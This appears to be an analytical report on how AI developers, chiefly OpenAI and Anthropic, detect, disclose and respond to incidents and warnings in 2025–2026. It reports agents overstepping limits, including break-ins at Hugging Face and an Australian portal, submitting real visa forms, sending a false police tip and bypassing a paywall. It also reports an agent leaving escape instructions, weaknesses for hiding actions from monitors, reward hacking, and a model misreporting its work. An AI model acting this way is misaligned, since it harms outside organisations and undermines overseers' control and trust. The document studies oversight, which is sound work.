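Investors can press managers to act on an incident, but only if they hear about it. Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many recorded incidents an investor could find in the reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They matched 307 incidents to 21 listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the twelve months after each incident. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307.

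| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The three legal cases are the least certain, because a second reader categorized all of them differently from the first. After reviewing them, Chincholikar and Chawla moved one into the top row, which would make the first two figures five and two.

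The general language was often only loosely related to the incident. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases. If a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, for example, a passage about chatbots and copyright would have been enough to count the incident among the 278.

Most of the seven incidents in the top two rows affected the company's accounts or led to legal action. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the seven was among the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors or the 70 involving misinformation and other harmful content. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 with limited harm, but these numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

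The researchers checked for disclosures their search had missed by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents in the bottom two rows. They found none, but calculate that the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. That figure is probably too low, because only 20 of the 40 came from the 278 incidents with general language, and the other 20 came from the small group with no related language. Finding no missed disclosures in 20 cases is compatible with a miss rate of about 14%, or about 39 of the 278 incidents. Even at that rate, about 85% of the 307 incidents would be missing from the filings.

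Companies rarely disclosed the incidents in these filings, but this does not show that managers were unaware of them. All 307 had attracted enough publicity to enter the database, so managers could easily have heard of them. Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. An incident that costs $5 million takes 0.005% of the profit of a company that earns $100 billion a year, so the board could discuss it at length without anyone mentioning it in a filing. Companies may also have told investors about incidents in earnings calls or on their own websites, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search.

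The study also doesn't cover failures that managers knew about but the public did not, since those never reached the database. It leaves out 243 incidents involving private companies as well. Anthropic, which had been private, filed papers with the SEC in October 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the risks the company described included government retaliation for its views on AI policy.

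Companies write much more readily about AI risk in general than about specific incidents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the statements were generic. A company can publish such a statement without changing anything, so the rise is weak evidence that companies respond to observed risk.

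### From act to discovery to disclosure

Developers can learn of some incidents long before the press does, because they keep logs of what their models do. Published dates show the delays in two cases from 2026. One is the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian portal for Medicare statistics, described earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

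In the other case, a model sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during Anthropic's tests of its models on simulated and real websites. The department did not process any of them. Anthropic's October report, which names no agencies, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that instead. It is unclear whether this was a visa form.

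The same report covers a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police, in which the model claimed to recall someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. The table includes the tip because its dates are more exact than those for the visa forms.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Visa forms (Anthropic) | Police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
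| Act | 19 June 2026 | August 2025 (19 forms), May 2026 (one) | 18 July 2026 |
| Developer discovered it | By 12 August | Late September 2026 | 28 September |
| Developer told those affected | 10 September | 8 October | 7 October |
| Public learned of it | 24 September | 9 October | By 9 October |
| From act to notification | 83 days | 13–14 months, 4–5 months | 81 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in, so some reports count 84 days.

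Press reports disagree on the year of the 19 visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) attributes the August 2025 date to a State Department official, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, relying on other press reports, gives August 2026. The first account is more direct, but if the second is right, Anthropic found these forms within about two months. The discovery date comes from a White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, which covers several incidents together.

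In the Philadelphia case, and probably in the Medicare case, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. This stage took 72 of the 81 days for the police tip and up to 54 of the 83 days for the portal. If the 2025 date is correct, it took more than a year for most of the visa forms.

OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs the portal saw the email a day and a half later. They took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The documents show when Australian officials learned of the breach, but not when OpenAI's executives did. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and possibly earlier.

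Logs are of little use until somebody searches them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic started a similar review of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by 27 July it was notifying three organisations whose systems its models had entered, according to The Decoder. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion and might never have learned of it without Anthropic's logs.

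Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The company came across those transcripts in August, while collecting material for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's October report did not give the total number of incidents found, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, so outsiders cannot tell how often such incidents happen.

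### Harm that a log does not show

A log can record that a model opened a website or submitted a form, but not what happens after a user closes the chat. An answer that cites an invented court case looks like any other answer until a lawyer or judge tries to find the case. The person in a fake sexual image may discover it before the developer does. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer normally has no log at all.

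Slow effects on users are even harder to detect. ThePrint describes an analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 7.9% of those about parenting. Relationship conversations were also longer, averaging 22 turns compared with fewer than seven for parenting, so pushback occurred roughly once per 100 turns in both. The difference may only reflect the length of the conversations, though arguing with the model also makes them longer, and parents might be more willing to accept what it tells them.

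Neither figure measures the quality of the advice. A parent who follows bad advice without complaint looks the same in the log as one who follows good advice. To find a harmful effect, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use the model, ideally after assigning access at random.

Incident databases are likely to miss harms that develop gradually. An entry describes an event with a date, and someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may never experience an event that a journalist could report. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit gets recorded, but milder harm to many more people could pass unnoticed.

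### Reporting rules and their effect on delay

The United States had no general rule requiring companies to report AI incidents during the period Chincholikar and Chawla studied. Listed companies must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the SEC build on this rule by defining certain AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, as material. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that others want a national incident database like those for aircraft and medical devices.

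On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It called the process "not optional", but PJ Media notes that it specified no penalties.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities, but this duty did not yet apply. Australia set up a taskforce to look for gaps in its reporting laws. Government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken any existing law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, and ministers planned to pass a bill in early 2027.

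OpenAI has also reportedly set its own deadlines for publishing incidents. An Australian official wrote in an email of 18 September, quoting news reports, that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The Medicare email came roughly 20 business days or more after OpenAI had recorded the breach. This doesn't show whether OpenAI meets its targets, because the Medicare email came before the official's message and the targets apply to publication.

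There is no good evidence yet that any of these measures shortens delays. Anthropic began notifying organisations at most four days after starting its July review, and notified police nine days after finding the false tip. Both responses were faster than OpenAI's, which took a month, but both came before the White House announcement, and three cases from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

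A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't shorten the delay before discovery. A requirement to notify those affected within four days of discovery would have cut at least 25 of OpenAI's 83 days, but only five of Anthropic's 81. A strict deadline might discourage developers from searching their logs, much as Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages testing. Continuous monitoring could reduce the delay before discovery. Anthropic has added automatic detection, which blocked all the incidents in its October report when the company tested it on them, but this was an easy test because Anthropic already knew about those incidents.

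The public may not find out about an incident even when the developer promptly notifies officials. In The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*, Anthropic confirms that Claude got around a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic had told the state and the White House three weeks earlier. Federal officials then urged Georgia to disclose the incident, but it did not. Anthropic's October report describes what seems to be the same case without naming the state, and the company said some affected parties had asked it to withhold names. Other developers could learn from the report how a model might get past such a paywall, but voters in Georgia could not tell that it concerned their state.

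## How AI developers have responded to warnings and to incidents

A developer that learns of a danger can cancel a release, stop training a model, or add a safeguard and continue. OpenAI and Anthropic did all of these in 2026. They made some of these decisions after worrying test results, before any known harm, and others after break-ins by their own models.

### Decisions that followed test results

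OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, links the protection a model needs to how dangerous its abilities look in tests. A model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical", the next level up, also needs them during development.

OpenAI has used the High rating as a precaution at least twice. In July 2025 it applied the rating in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses other software for its user, without firm evidence that the system warranted it. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI released both with extra safeguards. These were clear responses to observed risk, but they required fairly little sacrifice because OpenAI did not have to give up either launch.

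OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In later assessments led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical, making it the first to reach that level. The release began two days later, with the most advanced cyber functions open only to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned ordinary customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

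Later that month OpenAI cancelled a release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model, planned for October, was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was also better at completing complex tasks, so OpenAI was giving up a more capable product. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI planned to keep improving the underlying model for later versions. OpenAI therefore gave up an upgrade, which is a smaller loss than giving up a flagship model.

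Anthropic also acted on warnings during training. In February 2026, it was training Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and it added many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

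In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were producing new tasks faster than the company could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults and reinstated them only after repair. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* notes that, around the same time, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

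| Date and developer | Warning | Action | Delay before acting | What continued | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, OpenAI | Possible High rating for ChatGPT agent in biology | Extra safeguards | None (in place at launch) | The launch | Similar safeguards on later models |
| February 2026, OpenAI | Possible High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity | Extra safeguards | None (in place at launch) | The launch | Stronger safeguards at each later launch |
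| February 2026, Anthropic | Signs of cheating in training | Three days of training discarded | About three days of training | Training from an earlier point | None reported |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Faulty training tasks, overstretched checks | Freeze on changes to tasks | Unclear | Testing and repair of tasks | Freeze ended after about a month |
| April 2026, Anthropic | Cyber abilities of Mythos | No public release | Before release | Access for selected partners | Successor, Mythos 5, also limited to partners |
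| August 2026, OpenAI | Possible Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra | Slower development, later release | None reported | Some Astra training under tighter security | Release after about four weeks, with cyber limits |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Deception and overreach by GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled | Before release | Work on the underlying model | Model kept as a basis for later versions |

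Anthropic published its account of the February and April decisions on 31 August, after its models' break-ins had become public, so the company had a reason to stress its earlier caution. But the account also includes unflattering details. Human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

The security effort in April largely did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened in such an evaluation environment.

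### Weaker promises in the same year

In the same month that it discarded three days of training, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

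Fudenberg and Koh describe a problem in which neither of two firms can bring about a slowdown alone. A leading developer usually has a close competitor, and the developer itself judges the size of its lead. A pledge to stop that makes an exception for close competition therefore offers little protection when stopping would be most expensive.

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on 7 July 2026 that a third-party review had found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

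A company's written promises are an imperfect guide to what it does. Anthropic tightened its training checks within two months of loosening its pledge, and in August it paused part of its training although the pledge no longer required it to.

OpenAI's stated commitments became stricter after the breach. In August it said it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described a full safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other dangerous industries, as something to work towards. It resumed training three days later.

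### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's record before July was much less impressive. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal server and other instances of agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a later security incident did not know about the board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

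On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

On 4 July heavy activity by the agents caused the server to fail. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the server and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, after another alarm, and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

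Of the three early signs, only the outage led to repairs, and it was the only one that had disrupted OpenAI's work. The repairs restored the server and closed some security holes but did not change the agents' behaviour, and the agents soon found another way out.

This looks more like misjudgement and poor communication than a deliberate gamble. A warning cannot influence a decision-maker who never receives it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders do not know how many similar alarms were harmless. If staff had seen a hundred false alarms that month, letting the evaluation run on 27 June may have been a reasonable mistake.

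OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that alerts several teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. The June evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule it would stop unless they could show that it was safe to continue.

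OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI must pay this for as long as the monitoring continues, so the monitoring is a better sign of lasting change than a two-week pause, provided that OpenAI keeps it running.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused, and what has resumed

After the breach, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that had taken part in the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it.

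Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had also taken part in the break-in, remained available. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on the public version would have prevented the incident. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from tests OpenAI itself ran afterward.

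OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it had connected the breach to its agents. It gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and the test results on Astra, so not all of the delay can be counted as a response to damage. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the breach.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July because OpenAI had made its involvement public two days earlier. After finding that its models had entered outside systems, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation had resumed with new controls, as had most of the training, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

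Anthropic treated the breach at OpenAI as a warning about its own models and investigated, pausing its work only after it found problems. It names OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the investigation, so this case shows learning from another company more clearly than the airline study does.

In earlier reports on its models, Anthropic had described the two relevant faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. But it said its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

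OpenAI's second, broader pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run and also paused training, evaluation and internal tool use for all of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

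During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents escaped in several ways, sometimes reaching the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the faults they had used. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the resulting setup includes offline environments for training and testing.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

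### Harm to users

OpenAI's quickest reversal came in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, three days after completing the rollout. It had launched the update despite its testers' doubts because user trials had gone well. The decision was easy to reverse because the previous version still existed and customers were used to it. A company that must rebuild its research systems or turn away some of its customers has a stronger reason to wait.

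Protection for minors took longer. A 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August (Raine v. OpenAI). OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, about five months after the death and one month after the lawsuit. OpenAI may not have known of the death until shortly before the suit, so the five-month delay does not prove that it ignored the harm.

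A 14-year-old user of Character Technologies' chatbots died in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. The company announced some new protections then, but did not decide to bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters until October 2025. By that time the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children, and California had passed a law on such products. The death, the lawsuit and the new law could each have contributed to the decision.

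The families allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths, and the companies' later precautions are not proof that they did.

### Whether damage moved developers more than warnings

| Date and developer | Incident or reported harm | Action | Delay before acting | What continued | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, OpenAI | Flattery by GPT-4o | Return to previous version | Three days after full rollout | ChatGPT | None reported |
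| September 2025, OpenAI | Death of a teenage user | Parental controls | Five months from death, one from lawsuit | Use by teenagers | None reported |
| October 2025, Character Technologies | Death of a teenage user | Bar on open-ended chats for under-18s | 20 months from death, 12 from lawsuit | Teenagers' chats until late November | None reported |
| July 2026, OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face | Halt to some research use, two-week training pause | Eight days from first code run on Hugging Face to first stop | Smaller runs, other research, products | Largest run started 28 August |
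| July and August 2026, Anthropic | Break-ins at outside organisations | Pause in cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Up to several months from the events | Lower-risk training, products | Most work resumed by 31 August |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Unauthorised internet access | Pause in training, evaluation and internal tool use for top models | Same day | Released products | Training resumed 1 October |

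Two similar events at OpenAI, one before the Hugging Face breach and one after, allow a rough comparison. In May, staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, and the work continued. In September, a model did the same, and OpenAI stopped the run and paused all similar work. Neither event had caused known damage outside the company when OpenAI decided how to respond, but by September OpenAI knew from the breach what unauthorised internet access could lead to. Similarly, people in the near-miss experiments took more care when they saw a lucky escape as a disaster that almost happened.

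This comparison suggests that damage made OpenAI more responsive to later warnings, but other changes could also explain the difference. Monitoring had improved, the news reached people with the authority to stop the work, and the models were more capable. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the breach had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about developing larger systems safely. That supports the first explanation, but one anonymous source is weak evidence.

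OpenAI's strongest responses to test results also came after the breach. Before July, a worrying rating had led it to add safeguards to a launch. Afterwards, it delayed one model and kept another off the market because of test results. The responses differed partly because the Preparedness Framework requires more at the Critical level than at High. OpenAI would have had to slow Astra's development under its own rules even without the breach at Hugging Face.

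Developers can also use incidents to improve their tests. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the breach to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its public safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI can use these tests to check for this behavior before releasing a new model, but they cover only a situation it now knows to look for.

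Anthropic's record is the strongest evidence that developers sometimes act before damage occurs. It discarded training, froze changes to its training tasks and held back Mythos before it knew of any break-ins by its own models. The freeze, in April, lasted roughly as long as the company's partial training pause in the summer, but it was a smaller step because Anthropic could keep using the tasks.

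The kind of decision may matter as much as what triggered it. Most of the responses to warnings concerned a release, for which both companies had established tests and a point at which someone had to approve or refuse. An evaluation in progress had no such point, and both companies were slow to see that their evaluations could be dangerous. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and major training runs, and Anthropic's security effort had overlooked evaluations. The record fits the view that developers can act on observed risk when a rule specifies the response, and that damage matters more where they have no rule.

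### Publicity, regulators, rivals and investors

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret for long, so it is hard to tell how much of its response was due to the damage and how much to the publicity. The Medicare breach came to light with less publicity, and OpenAI took about a month to notify the agency after recording it. But OpenAI was handling a far larger investigation by then, which may also explain the delay.

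Publicity cannot explain why Anthropic discarded training in February, because nobody had yet discovered its models' break-ins and it faced no outside pressure over them. Publicity can also reward caution, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power. The decisions on Mythos and Astra may have brought some of this benefit. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra brought less, because a model that misleads its own users is not an attractive product.

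Pressure from regulators is a better explanation for OpenAI's September decision than for its July pause. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach in the last full week of August, after the two-week pause had ended, though OpenAI might still have expected an investigation when it began the pause. The pressure was much greater by late September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week. Releasing a model that caused another incident would have been especially damaging then.

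Rivals can give a developer reasons to release a model or to hold it back. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference. Both gave OpenAI a commercial reason to release Astra, which makes it more believable that the test results mattered to its decision. Cooperation could have made waiting easier, since the leading companies had signed a joint letter on slowing the pace of development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

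That article also reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, so the pause probably began before Anthropic made the claim. A developer can therefore slow down without its rivals knowing, and they may feel pressure to keep going even though their competitor has partly stopped.

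Planned share sales are harder to test as an explanation. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, about two months after its pauses, and companies prepare such filings well in advance. A company about to sell shares has reason to avoid a scandal and to tell investors about known risks. It also has reason to keep releasing products and to avoid appearing to have lost control of its models. Without knowing what Anthropic's executives discussed, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons mattered more.

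### Warnings that never become public

The public learned about the alarms of May and June 2026 because OpenAI investigated a disaster, and about the doubts over GPT-4o because it explained a failed launch. If a developer ignores a warning and nothing goes wrong, nobody has much reason to publish an account of it.

Warnings that developers act on can also stay private, so the public record could overstate or understate how often developers act. Suppose that developers receive 100 serious warnings in a year and act on half of them, and that one in ten of the ignored warnings leads to a public incident. If developers announce ten of the 50 warnings they acted on, outsiders will see ten heeded warnings and five ignored ones, an apparent response rate of 67%. If developers announce only two, the apparent rate falls to 29%, although they acted on half of the warnings in both cases.

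Every ignored warning in that record would also have led to an incident, when in fact only one in ten ignored warnings does. A reader could easily conclude that ignoring warnings is more dangerous than it is, or that developers ignore only the warnings that turn out to matter.

The number of undisclosed incidents may be very large. Mother Jones, relaying a report by Axios, wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around monitors and guardrails. Most of these incidents were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. By then, OpenAI had described six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and promised to report such cases in future. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

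## How well the evidence applies to AI developers

The public record is too incomplete to show how AI developers usually respond to risk, because so many warnings stay inside the companies. Studies of students, airlines and drug makers can fill part of the gap, but their findings apply to AI developers only if the causes of the behaviour they describe are also present in AI companies.

### How the settings differ

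| | Experiments | Accident studies | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Usually the players themselves, or another player in the liability games | Passengers, crew or patients, and the firm | Users and outsiders, and partly the firm |
| Who decides | One person, often a student or online volunteer | Managers and engineers, under a regulator | Executives and staff, mostly under the company's own rules |
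| Stakes | Small sums, about 27 euros on average in Bonn | Lives and large financial losses | Lives, and some of the world's most valuable companies |
| Length of delay | None, or a few rounds within one session | None for a crash, often years for a drug's side effects | Hours for a break-in, perhaps years for dependence on a chatbot |
| Quality of feedback | Exact and usually complete | Good after a crash, patchy for near misses | Logs for some events, little for slow harm to users |
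| Number of rivals | None, one or three | Often dozens or hundreds | A handful at the frontier |
| Chance to repeat | One race in some games, hundreds of rounds in others | Many flights or products of a similar kind | Several releases a year, each of a changed system |
| Can the decision-maker survive the worst outcome? | Yes | Usually, though some firms fail | Disputed |

The experiments may understate the problem in one respect. Players in Bonn and Bologna hurt themselves as well as others, and many still let the harm build up. A developer whose model breaks into another company's servers bears a smaller part of the damage than those players did, so it has less reason to hold back. But the players did not have to worry about customers, journalists or courts, all of which can make a company more careful.

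Airlines and drug makers resemble AI developers more closely in who decides and how much is at stake, but they learn under better conditions. An airline flies the same type of aircraft for decades, and government investigators examine its crashes. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later, so a lesson about one model may be out of date before anyone has fully learned it.

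All of these studies are limited to harms that the players or the industry could recover from (last row of the table). Players who lost money could play the next round, and airlines as a group survived every crash in the data. If an AI disaster could be so large that nobody recovers from it, no amount of evidence about learning from damage would be reassuring.

### Students, committees and small stakes

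Most of the experiments used students or online volunteers, who may not behave like executives. *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students* (Fréchette, 2015) reviewed studies that ran the same experiments with both groups, and found that the broad conclusions were usually the same. When professionals differ, they are not always more sensible. In Kirchler and colleagues' study, a ranking alone led finance professionals, but not students, to take more risk when they were behind. The near-miss experiments, in which a lucky escape reassured people, also included NASA staff.

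The use of student samples is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. The bigger difference is between how a person decides in an experiment and how the same person decides at work, with a boss, a deadline and colleagues who may object.

Companies also make important decisions in groups. According to Charness and Sutter's review, *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), groups tend to reason better than individuals about their own interests and often behave more selfishly towards others. A management team might therefore judge a risk to the company more accurately than any one manager would, but give less weight to a risk to outsiders.

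Whether a committee corrects an error depends on whether its members share their observations or only their votes. In the button experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, 72% of students who learned by trial chose the gamble with the rare large loss. If five such students voted independently, the majority would choose it about 86% of the time. But each had drawn from that gamble only about seven times, and pooling their observations would give them 35 draws. The chance of never seeing a loss that occurs on 10% of draws would then fall from 48% for one student to 2.5% for the group.

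Unlike members of such a committee, each player in the Bonn groups chose separately and kept the gains. The higher contributions there are therefore evidence about rivals who share a hazard, not colleagues who decide together. How a choice is described also affects what people do. Egberts and colleagues cite work by Andreoni (1995) in which people cooperated much less when the same incentives were presented as a shared harm instead of a shared benefit. Developers who see their work as a benefit to the world may behave differently from players told that each point hurts the group.

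Small stakes are also a reasonable concern. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that higher pay helped most where extra effort improves performance, and often left average behaviour unchanged. But *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) found that people became clearly more cautious when real payoffs rose to 20 times their original size or more.

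High stakes do not guarantee that AI executives will be very cautious, because caution also costs money. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A delay that reduced that value by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion, while much of the harm it prevented might have fallen on other people.

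### Reacting to damage more than to risk

This finding applies to AI developers only if the people who can stop a run or a release respond less to a warning than to the same information after someone has been hurt. That is plausible, because stopping means a certain loss now, while the harm is only possible. The warning may also never reach them. On 3 August 2026, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reports of several internal "red flags" before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, one agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's infrastructure.

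A threshold set in advance can block this mechanism because the company decides what a test result will mean before it knows what it would lose by stopping, so nobody has to be persuaded at the time. Monitoring can help with warnings that would otherwise get lost. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so it may do less well against a different kind of danger. Somebody also has to act on the alert, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff saw one and let the evaluation continue.

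On 30 November 2026, Anthropic gave a possible example of acting on risk alone. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

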